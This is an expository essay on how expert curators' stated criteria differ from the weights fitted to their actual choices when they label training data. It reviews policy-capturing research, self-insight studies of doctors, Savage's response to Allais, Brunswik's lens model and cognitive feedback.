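# Confronting experts with gaps between their stated rules and their choices to settle intent

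## An expert whose rules and choices disagree

Engineers usually train a machine learning system to judge like an expert by giving it examples of her judgement. A physician, for example, picks the better of two answers to a medical question, and after several thousand picks the system can imitate her. A *curator* is an expert who selects, ranks or labels examples for a system to learn from. Curators often write down their criteria as well, and the criteria and the picks do not always agree. One remedy is to show the curator the mismatches and ask her which she meant. Psychologists tried versions of this on human judges long before anyone trained a language model. But psychologists, economists and philosophers have all found reasons to doubt that the curator's answer settles what she meant.

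Dataset builders already collect rules and choices together. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians chose between medical answers in 7,034 cases. Physicians also revised each case's rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, until an independent colleague accepted it. The labelling system in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) requires an expert to label every contested piece of text and explain the label in writing. A language model then uses both the label and the explanation to rewrite the labelling instructions.

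### Answers A and B

Consider an invented curator, a physician who picks answers to medical questions for a training set. She says that accuracy counts for 60% of her judgement, clarity for 30% and length for 10%, with longer answers scoring higher on length. These weights are her *stated rule*: the criteria or weights that an expert says she uses or wants used. ("Uses" and "wants used" are different things, and the difference will matter.)

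A statistician now takes several hundred of her picks and finds that weights of 35% for accuracy, 20% for clarity and 45% for length best reproduce them. A model of an expert's judgement fitted to her actual choices is called her *captured policy*. Here is how two answers, A and B, score under her stated rules and under her captured policy.

| | Stated weight | Fitted weight | Answer A | Answer B |
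|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 35% | 9 | 6 |
| Clarity | 30% | 20% | 8 | 6 |
| Length | 10% | 45% | 2 | 9 |
| Total under the stated rule | | | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Total under the captured policy | | | 5.65 | 7.35 |

Each total is a weighted sum. Under the stated rule, A scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.0 and comfortably beats B. Under the captured policy, A scores 0.35 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.45 × 2 = 5.65 and loses to B by the same margin.

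The pair is a *conflict*, meaning a case, or pair of cases, on which the stated rule disagrees with the expert's choice or captured policy. Many pairs are not conflicts. For example, an answer that is more accurate, clearer and longer than its rival wins under both sets of weights. The choice between A and B depends on how much weight length gets. If the physician keeps accuracy and clarity at two to one, the answers tie when length carries about 28% of the weight. She says she gives length 10%, but she seems to give it 45%. *Self-insight* is the degree to which a person's stated rule matches her captured policy, and the physician's self-insight about length looks poor.

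Real clinicians show a milder version of the pattern. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded choices by clinicians between answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. In the roughly 5,200 comparisons with the necessary ratings, they seldom contradicted themselves outright, choosing the answer they had rated lower on accuracy 2.1% of the time and the one they had rated lower on harmlessness 4.0% of the time. Far more often, the chosen answer scored no higher than the other, in 39.0% of comparisons for accuracy and 46.0% for harmlessness. Chosen answers also tended to be longer.

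Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. They may be right, but most of those comparisons are ties, which don't show a conflict between a clinician's rule and her choice. If she finds two answers equally accurate, she has to choose on some other ground, and her rule may well allow that.

### Why the two might differ

Suppose that length biases her. She wants accuracy, but long answers look thorough, and late in a session she assumes they are as good as they look. Her preference for B is then a mistake by her own standards, so the system should follow her stated rule and discount the picks that break it. Elhassan and colleagues do something similar when they re-rank their models. Wherever a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher on accuracy or harmlessness, they flip the recorded preference.

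But length may stand for something she forgot to mention. She may care whether an answer lists the warning signs, the interactions with other drugs, and the point at which the patient should go to hospital. Longer answers tend to include these things. The statistician gave his model no cue for completeness, so length gets the weight in the model instead. Flipping her picks to match her stated rule would then teach a system to pass over answers that include the warning signs. Training on the captured policy would hardly be better, since it would reward padding. The remedy is to add a cue for completeness, score every answer on it, and fit the model again.

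It is hard to tell from choices alone which of these two cases applies. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The better documents were also longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and gave 300 such comparisons to returning lawyers. Assuming that extra length helps the better document as much as brevity hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in picking the better document was associated with length. Yang and colleagues decline to call this a bias, because good legal work deals with edge cases and ambiguities, which takes space.

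In a starker example, *CLR-voyance* (2026) reports that raters of answers about spine cases preferred the longer one in 98.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. The paper attributes this to its own model, which wrote long answers that also included more of the relevant clinical content. For obesity cases, the longer answer won 77.9% of the time overall but only 37.0% in one pairing of models, a reversal that a preference for length alone should not produce.

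How researchers label the cues is a related problem. Elhassan and colleagues found that a group of "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But our physician lists clarity among her criteria, and she might well add completeness if someone reminded her of it.

She may also never have had a settled view. She may have written 10% only because the form had a box for length, and her picks may have drifted with the order of the answers and whatever she had read last. If so, neither the rule nor the picks reflect her *intent*, meaning what she wants the system to do, including in cases she has not seen. A system that extrapolated confidently from either would be deciding for her. It should keep both readings open, hold off on pairs like A and B, and ask her to think about some of them.

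Finally, the statistician may be wrong. A few hundred picks give poor estimates of three weights when the cues rise and fall together. A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of model. Suppose a physician rejects any answer below 7 on accuracy and takes the longest of what remains. She has no fixed weight for accuracy, and a model that assigns her one will misdescribe her. Offered A and B, she picks A, as her stated rule implies, whatever the captured policy predicts, so the curator has nothing to correct. The statistician should test his model on picks that he did not use to fit it, gather more picks, and try another form of model. He could also show her A and B without the weights and see which she takes.

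The weights are the same in all these stories, 10% on one sheet and 45% on the other. Comparing the sheets more carefully will not show which story is true, which is the main reason to go back to the physician.

### What asking her is for

In a *confrontation*, someone shows an expert a conflict between her stated rules and her choices and invites her to resolve it. Her answer is the *verdict*. She can change the rule, change the choice, change both, or leave the conflict unresolved. People arrange confrontations for quite different purposes, which they often conflate.

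Some want to make the expert more accurate, which requires an independent result to check her judgments against, such as what the biopsy found or whether the patient recovered. The classic method is *cognitive feedback*, which shows a person how she weighs cues and how those cues relate to the outcome, rather than only whether her answer was right. The exercise has worked if her later diagnoses improve, and what she said when she first saw her weights hardly matters.

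An investigator may instead want a diagnosis of whether bias, a forgotten criterion, an unsettled mind or a bad model produced the gap. In that case the expert's verdict is only evidence, and possibly poor evidence, since she may blame tiredness when completeness drove her choice. He can test how far to trust her by planting a *sham conflict*, which uses a rule or choice that is not hers, to see whether her verdicts track anything real. If she fluently explains why she picked an answer that she actually rejected, her explanations of real conflicts deserve less credit.

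The people building the training set have a third aim, which is to get a decision about A and B and about thousands of pairs like them. They can't use a biopsy to check how much length ought to count, and they regard the physician as the person entitled to decide. At best she reaches what philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, adjusting general rules and particular judgements to each other until they agree. At worst she falls into *rationalization*, which can look similar from the outside but involves constructing reasons to fit a choice or rule she has already adopted and mistaking them for the reasons she had.

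Explaining an expert's past choices does not settle what she wants the system to do. Suppose the investigator proves that length swayed her and completeness did not. She may still reply that she wants the system to favour long answers because patients take length as a sign of effort. This is false as an account of her past choices, but it may be a perfectly good instruction.

### Savage at lunch

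One expert left a careful record of his own verdict. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, set out axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. Leonard Savage meant them as norms, to police his own decisions. In May 1952 he presented them at a symposium in Paris, where the French economist Maurice Allais was presenting a critique of the theory they support. During a lunch break, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount, Allais asked him to choose within two pairs of hypothetical gambles. In the dollar version that Savage printed, the first pair was:

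- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

The second pair was:

- Gamble 3: $500,000 with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89.
- Gamble 4: $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, and nothing with probability 0.90.

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. In the first pair, a chance at a very large fortune does not seem worth even a small risk of losing a large one. In the second pair, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the bigger prize looks better.

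Together the two choices violate his theory, under which a person should maximize expected utility, the sum of each prize's value to her, U, weighted by its probability. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 implies, after subtracting 0.89 U($500,000) from both sides, that 0.11 U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U($0). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 implies, after subtracting 0.89 U($0) from both sides, that 0.11 U($500,000) is smaller than that same sum. No values for the prizes can satisfy both inequalities.

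On reflection Savage redescribed the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Savage's choice makes no difference in either pair. He therefore set those tickets aside, following his "sure-thing principle" that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. On the remaining eleven tickets, the two pairs are identical. In each, he had to decide whether to give up a sure $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. His taste was to keep the $500,000, so he concluded that he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that he had "corrected an error" by switching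 to Gamble 3.

In the vocabulary above, the axiom was Savage's stated rule, the two gambles he took were his choices, Allais confronted him with the conflict, and his verdict was to change a choice. His own view allowed a different verdict, since he held that anyone who kept both preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the axiom. He could also have changed the other choice, because taking Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 would have satisfied the axiom equally well. He decided which choice to change only by his preference for the sure $500,000.

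Savage explains his error with a comparison. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 feels hardly different, until he reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage describes a change of mind well, but he does not explain why the second way of looking at the radio is correct. Dietrich and colleagues make the same objection about the gambles. Savage knew all the prizes and probabilities at lunch, and he made no mistake in reasoning about them. He had one preference under one description of the gambles and the opposite preference under another. He sided with the description that his own theory treats as fundamental, and he admitted that his first choices still attracted him.

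In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) later presented laboratory subjects with such conflicts. They call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would not maintain it once she understood the full implications of the axiom and her choices. By that definition Savage made a mistake, but the definition covers two different possibilities. He may have preferred Gamble 3 all along and misreported his preference over lunch, in which case anyone learning from his choices should treat the first one as noise. Or he may have preferred Gamble 4 until he considered the lottery table, in which case his first choice accurately recorded a preference he later gave up.

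Savage's own words don't settle whether he discovered that he had never really preferred Gamble 4 or his preference changed. Writing about a similar case, three preferences that run in a circle, he reported that when he looks at them side by side, at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more." The first half of that remark describes discovering that the preference was never real, and the second half describes losing it.

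## How the gap between stated rules and choices is measured

Savage needed only two choices to see that he had broken his axiom, but it takes more to show that an expert's choices don't match her stated weights. If the physician picks B over A once, she may have misread A. To show that length accounts for 45% of her judgement when she says it accounts for 10%, a statistician needs many choices and a model that links them to length and the other cues. Psychologists call this procedure *policy capturing*, or judgement analysis.

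### From picks to weights

The statistician first chooses the cues, which are the pieces of information that might sway the expert and that he can score. Here they are accuracy, clarity and length, each scored from 0 to 10. He then collects cases in which the cues vary separately, because if every accurate answer is also long, he can't tell whether she likes accuracy or length.

Next the expert judges the cases. In most psychological studies she rates them one at a time, and the analyst fits a linear regression:

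rating = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × clarity + b₃ × length + error

He chooses the coefficients (the b's) that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Our physician picks between two answers instead of rating them, so he works with the differences between the answers and fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of picking the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

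where d = 0.70 × difference in accuracy + 0.40 × difference in clarity + 0.90 × difference in length.

Suppose those are the coefficients that fit her picks best. They add up to 2.0, and dividing each by 2.0 gives the relative weights of her captured policy: 35%, 20% and 45%. Answer A beats B by 3 points on accuracy and 2 on clarity and loses by 7 on length, so d is 2.1 + 0.8 − 6.3 = −3.4, and the model gives her a 3% chance of picking A. (The total of 2.0 matters too. Had she applied the same weights more erratically, all three coefficients would have been smaller in the same proportion, and the model would have given A a better chance.)

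The last step is to ask the expert for her own weights. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on British general practitioners, Harries (1995) traces the usual method to Paul Hoffman, who in 1960 had judges divide 100 points among the cues. Other researchers have asked for ratings, pairwise comparisons or slices of a pie chart. The method seems to matter less than one might expect. Harries tabulates the results of a 1975 study in which Cook and Stewart tried seven methods on people judging applications. Depending on the method, the stated weights accounted for 72% to 76% of the variation in judgements with three cues, and 49% to 58% with seven.

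Hoffman also cautioned that a regression of this kind is "paramorphic", meaning that it reproduces the pattern of someone's judgements without describing the thinking behind them. A weight of 0.45 can fit the physician's judgements even if the physician doesn't multiply anything by 0.45 when making them.

### Scoring the gap

The statistician now has two sets of weights, 60/30/10 and 35/20/45. He could correlate the weights themselves, which gives −0.29. Or he could use each set to score a large number of answers and correlate the scores, which gives 0.77 if the three cues vary equally and independently. So the physician's self-insight looks either worse than none or fairly good, depending on the measure. The second measure is more useful to someone training a system, because it reflects how often the two policies would lead to different picks, and a correlation across only three weights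 means very little.

The second measure can also be used to compare her stated weights with equal weights. A rule that weights accuracy, clarity and length equally would produce scores that correlate at 0.96 with those of her captured policy, a closer match than her stated weights give.

In *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1986) had 89 British and Australian rheumatologists judge the severity of disease in "paper patients", written cases giving clinical and laboratory findings. Harries reports that there were 50 cases with ten cues, and that the doctors stated their policies by dividing 100 points. The importance they gave to the different findings varied widely from one doctor to the next. Their stated policies predicted their own judgements poorly, accounting for an average of 39%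 of the variation (r², the squared correlation between prediction and judgement). Weighting the findings equally accounted for 41%, and predicted better than the stated policy for 49 of the 89 doctors. Harries gives the figure for regression as 73%.

The 73% somewhat overstates how well regression predicts the judgements. The analyst chose the weights after seeing those judgements, and ten weights fitted to 50 cases will reflect some chance variation as well as the policy. A standard correction lowers the figure to about 66%. That is still a wide gap, and studies that test both policies on fresh cases also find one.

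Stated weights sometimes do better than equal weights. Harries also tabulates a 1981 study by Fisch and colleagues of doctors judging depression, in which stated weights accounted for 49% of the variation and equal weights for only 25%. So doctors sometimes know a good deal about which cues matter most to them. But the 1986 result shows that a confident list of weights may add nothing useful beyond which cues to look at and in which direction they point.

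An earlier and much smaller study suggests one way specialists could do so badly. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1983), in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II. Judging 'current disease activity'*, modelled the judgements that two rheumatologists made about real and paper patients. Models with only three clinical variables explained over 94% of the variance. The two doctors' models differed markedly from each other and from what each doctor believed about his or her own behaviour.

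If doctors typically rely on a few findings, a rule that spreads 100 points over ten will predict their judgements poorly. For example, if a doctor gives equal weight to three of ten unrelated findings, ignores the other seven, and applies her rule without error, a rule that weights all ten equally will account for just 30% of the variation in her judgements.

### Which weights people get wrong

The usual mistake is to spread the points too thinly. Harries reports that a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate that of a few major ones. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, 98% of participants said they had used all four available cues, but only 26% had done so.

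*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) gives the clearest cue-by-cue picture of this pattern. The researchers used a computer to show general practitioners around Plymouth 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. The patients varied on 13 cues, generated at random with every correlation between cues below 0.20. For each patient, the doctors clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Afterwards, they stated the direction of each cue's influence on their decisions and rated its strength from 0 to 10.

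Cholesterol level ranked first both in the doctors' stated rules and in their actual judgements, but the rankings of the other cues differed. Of the 34 doctors interviewed, 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, and the median rating of its influence was 7 out of 10. It had a statistically significant effect on the judgements of only 7 of the 33 doctors with usable data. Diabetes also had a median rating of 7, but it made 20 doctors significantly more likely to prescribe. When Evans and colleagues plotted the stated weights against the weights fitted to the doctors' judgements, the points formed a triangle, because doctors had usually ignored the cues they said they ignored but may or may not have used the cues they said they used.

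"Had a significant effect" is a demanding test, though. With 130 cases, 13 cues and a model that explains half the variation in a doctor's judgements, a weight has to reach about 0.13 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The average weight for family history was 0.06, so the count of seven probably misses some doctors who gave it a little weight. The comparison with diabetes is harder to explain away. The doctors rated the two cues equally, but diabetes had an average weight of 0.15 in their decisions.

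One explanation for the gap is that people report what they look at. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes an experiment in which 30 general practitioners had to choose which information to see about each patient. Their choices resembled their ratings of how much each piece of information influenced them, but not the pattern of what actually influenced their judgements.

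That would also explain our physician. Perhaps she spends most of her time checking each answer for accuracy, and so she says that accuracy is most of her judgement. But if the two answers are equally accurate, as they often were for the clinicians whom Elhassan and colleagues studied, she has to choose between them on some other basis. Her report would then correctly describe her effort but overstate how much accuracy affects her choices.

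### Picking one's own policy out of a set

People may know their policies but be unable to put them into numbers. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested this in a 1989 study by asking people to recognise their own policies. As Harries describes it, 40 students judged job offers on 19 cues. The researchers fitted a policy to each student's judgements, then asked the students to find their own among everyone else's. The students did so far more often than expected by chance, although the weights they had stated poorly matched those in their fitted policies.

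In the follow-up, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) had students judge 100 potential room-mates. Some students saw six cues and others twelve, and within each group the cues were either unrelated or correlated as they would be in life. The researchers fitted the policies to 70 of the cases and kept 30 for testing. According to Harries, the students again recognized their captured policies at well above chance, and did best with twelve unrelated cues. In three of the four conditions, they were even better at recognizing the weights they had stated, perhaps because they remembered some of the numbers.

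Students can pick their own policy out of a set by knowing only what distinguishes it from the others, so Harries seems right not to conclude that they had good self-insight all along. A student who knows that she minds smoking more than her friends do can look for the policy with a large weight on smoking and ignore everything else. The results fit this explanation. The twelve-cue students with correlated cues had the closest match of any group between stated and captured weights, but they were worse at recognising their policies than the twelve-cue students with unrelated cues. Their judgements also resembled one another's more, which made their policies harder to tell apart.

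Doctors do not seem to share the students' advantage in recognizing their stated weights. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports that when 32 general practitioners tried to identify their own policies among their colleagues', they were no better at finding the policy they had stated than the one fitted to their decisions. Doctors who can't recognize a rule they stated may not have held it very firmly.

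### Gaps that the method creates

Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that the captured policy and the stated rule are both estimates of the judge's policy. The analyst infers the first from her judgements and elicits the second by asking her, and an error in either step can make the two disagree even if she knows exactly how she decides. The comparison described so far leaves out errors in the first step because it treats the captured policy as the truth.

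The physician said 60% for accuracy, but nobody had told her what it was a percentage of. She may have meant that a point of accuracy is worth six points of length, or that accuracy explains most of the differences between her picks, which depends on the answers she happened to see. Researchers usually report standardized weights, which they calculate by multiplying each coefficient by how much its cue varies across the cases. If the answers in her set had varied only half as much in accuracy as in clarity and length, her standardized weights would have been 21% for accuracy, 24% for clarity and 55% for length, even though she valued a point of accuracy exactly as before. Similarly, the patients in the study by Evans and colleagues all had cholesterol between 6.5 and 8.0 millimoles per litre, so a doctor who answered with his whole practice in mind, including patients with normal cholesterol,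 would have been describing a different set of cases.

Correlated cues make it harder to estimate how much weight each one gets. If accuracy and length correlate at 0.9, the uncertainty in their fitted weights is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated, and a few unusual picks can shift a large share of the weight from one to the other. Inventing cases with unrelated cues, as Evans and colleagues did, solves this but produces some odd patients. Low self-insight also appears with real cases. In *Justice judgments*, 49 employees rated the fairness of 56 performance appraisals taken from their own organization. Their policies were fairly consistent across similar situations, but their descriptions of those policies still showed limited self-insight. Paper cases can also be realistic. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I. Rheumatologists' opinions*, assessments of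 paper patients correlated at 0.901 with assessments of the same patients seen in person.

A weighted sum cannot express some rules. Suppose a doctor considers what the patient wants only when the patient's risk is high enough to justify the drug, which is one case in five. In those cases, a request for treatment raises her likelihood of prescribing by 50 points, and in the rest it has no effect. A linear model averages this to 10 points, so the patient's attitude appears to matter little. The doctor says it matters a great deal, and she is right about the cases where she considers it. Harries tested this possibility on her own data and rejected it as an explanation for the overrated cues. In other studies, decision rules built from interviews with doctors, though more flexible than a weighted sum, have generally predicted the doctors' judgements less well than a plain regression.

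That is reassuring about the averages, but any particular expert may still be an exception, so an analyst fitting one curator's policy should still try a threshold model and an interaction or two. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, make this part of the measurement. Their method allows for several strategies, identifies the one that a person's choices reveal, and compares it with the person's own account.

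Experts may respond to cues the analyst didn't see, and this is a worse problem with curators than with rheumatologists. A paper patient consists only of the findings the researcher wrote down. A 400-word medical answer contains far more than three scores can record, and its length might be a proxy for completeness, among other things. A cue can also mean more to an expert than its label suggests. Some of the general practitioners who were less likely to prescribe to smokers explained that they were withholding the drug to get the patient to stop smoking. The fitted weight on "smoker" was real, but it reflected a bargaining strategy that no list of risk factors would include.

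Finally, the analyst may not have enough data. In a thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. The attribute that mattered most in a person's choices matched the one they ranked first for only 12.9% of people, close to the one in nine expected by chance if every attribute were equally likely to come top. But with only three choices per attribute, even someone with perfect self-insight could easily appear to lack it.

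### The ceiling on any model

An expert may also judge the same case differently on a second viewing, because she is tired or has just read something alarming. Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues report in *Clinical judgement analysis* that some rheumatologists applied their policies so inconsistently that they disagreed with colleagues whose underlying policies were similar.

Inconsistency puts a ceiling on how well any policy, stated or captured, can predict an expert. Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable part, T, which depends on the case, and a random part, e, which is fresh each time:

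rating = T + e

When she rates the same cases twice, only T is common to both occasions. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is therefore the stable share of the variance:

correlation of repeated ratings = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

Suppose T accounts for 81% of the variance in a single set of ratings, and the noise, e, accounts for the rest. A model can predict T but not e, so even a perfect model of T would correlate with those ratings at only √0.81 = 0.90. A model that does better has fitted some of the noise, and it will do worse on new ratings.

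A similar limit applies to picks. If the physician makes the same pick on 82% of the pairs she sees twice, no model can predict more than 90% of her picks. (Someone who makes her usual pick 90% of the time agrees with herself with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.)

The rheumatologists' stated policies look better once the ceiling is taken into account. If their repeated judgements had correlated at 0.81, the 39% that their stated policies explained would be nearly half of what any policy could explain. But inconsistency can't account for the gap between that 39% and the 73% explained by the fitted policies, because both were predicting the same judgements and faced the same ceiling. Random error also doesn't favour one cue over another. It makes all the fitted weights less certain and may push a small one below statistical significance, but it doesn't tend to turn a weight of 10% into one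 of 45%.

The ceiling also helps to separate the explanations for the physician's gap. Suppose her repeated ratings of single answers correlate at 0.95, but the three-cue model explains only 60% of the variance in new ratings. Then something stable that the model lacks, such as completeness or a threshold, is driving her judgement. If her repeated ratings instead correlate at 0.6 and the model explains 58%, the model explains nearly all the variance that any model could, and much of the rest is her inconsistency. The test cannot distinguish a bias from a considered preference, since she may apply either very reliably.

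If the expert remembers her first answer when she rates a case again, she will look more consistent than she is. If months pass between the two sessions, she may have changed her policy, in which case the model of random error around a fixed T no longer holds.

### Listing the conflicts

The statistician can then score every pair in the training set with both policies and mark the pairs on which they disagree. If the cues vary equally and independently and the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the physician's two sets of weights favour different answers in about 22% of pairs. If every cue correlates with every other at 0.5, the figure falls to about 12%. That is still 600 conflicts in a set of 5,000 pairs, and many of them are not worth the physician's time.

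| Pair | Difference in accuracy, clarity, length | Margin under the stated rule | Margin under the captured policy | Predicted chance that she picks the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +3, +2, −7 | +1.7 | −1.7 | 3% |
| C and D | +2, 0, −2 | +1.0 | −0.2 | 40% |
| E and F | +1, 0, −5 | +0.1 | −1.9 | 2% |

C and D are weak evidence of a conflict, because the captured policy favors D so slightly that she would still pick C, as her stated rule implies, two times in five. E and F are weak evidence for the opposite reason. The captured policy strongly favors F, but her stated rule barely favors E. If she had given length a weight of 12% instead of 10%, keeping accuracy and clarity at two to one, the rule would have favored F, and people don't state weights that precisely. A and B are stronger evidence, because the captured policy clearly favors B and only a large change to her stated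 weights would make the rule favor B too.

To apply this to thousands of pairs, the statistician needs a margin of error for each policy. For the stated rule, he can ask her for ranges, say 5% to 20% for length, and keep only the pairs where every weighting within those ranges gives the same winner. For the captured policy, he can use the bootstrap. He draws a sample of the same size from her picks, allowing repeats, refits the model, and does this a thousand times. He keeps a pair if at least 95% of the refitted models give a different winner from her stated rule and the predicted chance that she follows the rule is low, perhaps under 20%. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement and depend on how many pairs she is willing to discuss.

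He should choose a few of the surviving pairs for each cue that seems responsible for the disagreement, rather than show her the twenty with the largest disagreements. A model's errors can produce large disagreements just as her policy can, so the top twenty will include the pairs on which the model is most wrong. They may also be twenty versions of the same long, inaccurate answer.

The physician's recorded picks can also be mistaken. Suppose she follows her stated rule but slips at random on one pick in ten. In 1,000 pairs she will break the rule about 100 times, and all of these apparent conflicts will be slips. Showing her those 100 pairs again, mixed with others and without her earlier answers, should leave about ten on which she breaks the rule twice. Showing her those ten again in the same way should leave about one. Repeating pairs also catches a faulty model of her choices, since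 the model may predict B where she picks A every time she sees the pair afresh.

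## Cognitive feedback, or showing experts a model of their own judgement

A statistician who has fitted a model to the physician's picks can show her the model before showing her any particular conflict. She would see a chart with three bars, 35% for accuracy, 20% for clarity and 45% for length, and could say whether she wants to judge that way. Psychologists have given people this kind of cognitive feedback since the 1960s and have a fairly good idea which parts of it help. But they mostly wanted to make people more accurate, so they chose tasks with a correct answer, whereas there is no correct answer to how much length ought to count.

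### Brunswik's lens

Cognitive feedback comes from *social judgment theory*, which the American psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues set out in 1975. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe it as a framework for studying judgement rather than a theory that makes its own predictions. Hammond took the central idea from his teacher Egon Brunswik, who worked mainly on perception. Brunswik held that people cannot directly observe the things they most need to judge, such as how far away a tree is or how ill a patient is, so they have to combine cues that are each unreliable.

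Brunswik drew this as a lens, with the hidden state, or *criterion*, on the left, the cues in the middle and the judgement on the right. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge on the judgement. Each line on the left represents how closely a cue tracks the criterion. The lines on the right represent how much the person relies on each cue, and a captured policy describes only this half of the lens.

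Hammond first applied the lens model to clinicians in 1955. One of his students had asked ten of them to estimate the IQs of 78 patients from their Rorschach tests, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Hammond fitted one regression to the patients' real IQ scores and another to each clinician's estimates, using the same four cues, and compared the weights. Some clinicians relied on cues that were uninformative about IQ, and others neglected useful ones.

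### The lens model equation

In 1964 Hammond's group turned the picture into an equation. This is the simplified version that Tucker published the same year:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Every term is a correlation.

- rₐ, or *achievement*, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the true values.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the true values and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
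- Rₛ is the correlation between the person's judgements and the weighted sum that best fits them. It measures how closely she sticks to one set of weights.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It measures how well her weights match the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if she responds to something real that neither sum includes, such as a threshold.

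Suppose our physician also predicts how ill her pneumonia patients will become, using their breathing rate, age and temperature. The weights that best predict the outcome are 60%, 30% and 10%. Hers are 35%, 20% and 45%, because she worries too much about fever. These are the same numbers as before, so if the cues vary equally and independently, G is again 0.77. Let Rₑ be 0.80, Rₛ be 0.90 and C be 0.10. Then:

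rₐ = 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.44 = 0.55 + 0.03 = 0.58

That is a typical score. Dhami and Mumpower cite a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which achievement averaged 0.56 across 249 studies.

If the physician adopted the correct weights but was no more consistent than she is now, her achievement would rise to 0.75. If she kept her own weights but applied them with perfect consistency, it would rise only to 0.62. She therefore has much more to gain from learning how the cues relate to pneumonia than from becoming more consistent. Doing both would raise her achievement only to 0.80, the limit for any weighted sum of these three cues.

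Hammond's group used the equation to reanalyze a study by Grebstein in which clinicians at three levels of sophistication predicted the IQs of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues. Grebstein had concluded that performance did not increase with experience. Hammond's group broke the scores down and found that the three groups of clinicians were about equally consistent, but the more sophisticated ones weighted the cues better. Hammond's group also put the limit of achievement on this task at 0.79, which is probably too high, since the standard correction for fitting ten weights to only 30 patients lowers it to about 0.65.

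### Which kind of feedback helps

The simplest feedback is to tell people the right answer after each judgement. Psychologists call this *outcome feedback*, and people learn surprisingly slowly from it when cues are unreliable. Even if the physician used perfect weights for pneumonia, some patients would do much worse than she predicted, and she might then change the correct weights.

In 1965, Todd and Hammond tried an alternative to outcome feedback. Participants made eight blocks of 25 judgements, and for each block the researchers told them how accurate they had been, how much they had relied on each cue and how much weight each cue deserved. Their judgements were significantly more accurate than those of people who received outcome feedback. But because the researchers gave them all this information together, nobody could tell which kind had helped.

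In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the studies that followed and divided cognitive feedback into three kinds. For the pneumonia example, they would be:

- *Task information*, about the world: breathing rate deserves 60% of the weight and temperature 10%.
- *Cognitive information*, about the person's own policy: she gives temperature 45%.
- *Functional validity information*, about the match between the two: her predictions correlate with the outcomes at 0.58, and her weights match the correct ones at 0.77.

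The reviewers concluded that task information seemed to cause the improvements. Telling people about their own policies, without telling them whether those policies were good, helped little.

Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, then tested this directly. They asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later the students made the predictions again, after being randomly assigned to one of five groups: task information, cognitive information, both, both plus functional validity information, or no feedback. All the groups with task information did significantly better than the group with no feedback. Students who received only cognitive information, which showed them their own policies, did no better than those who received no feedback. Adding the other kinds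 of feedback to task information did not improve predictions further.

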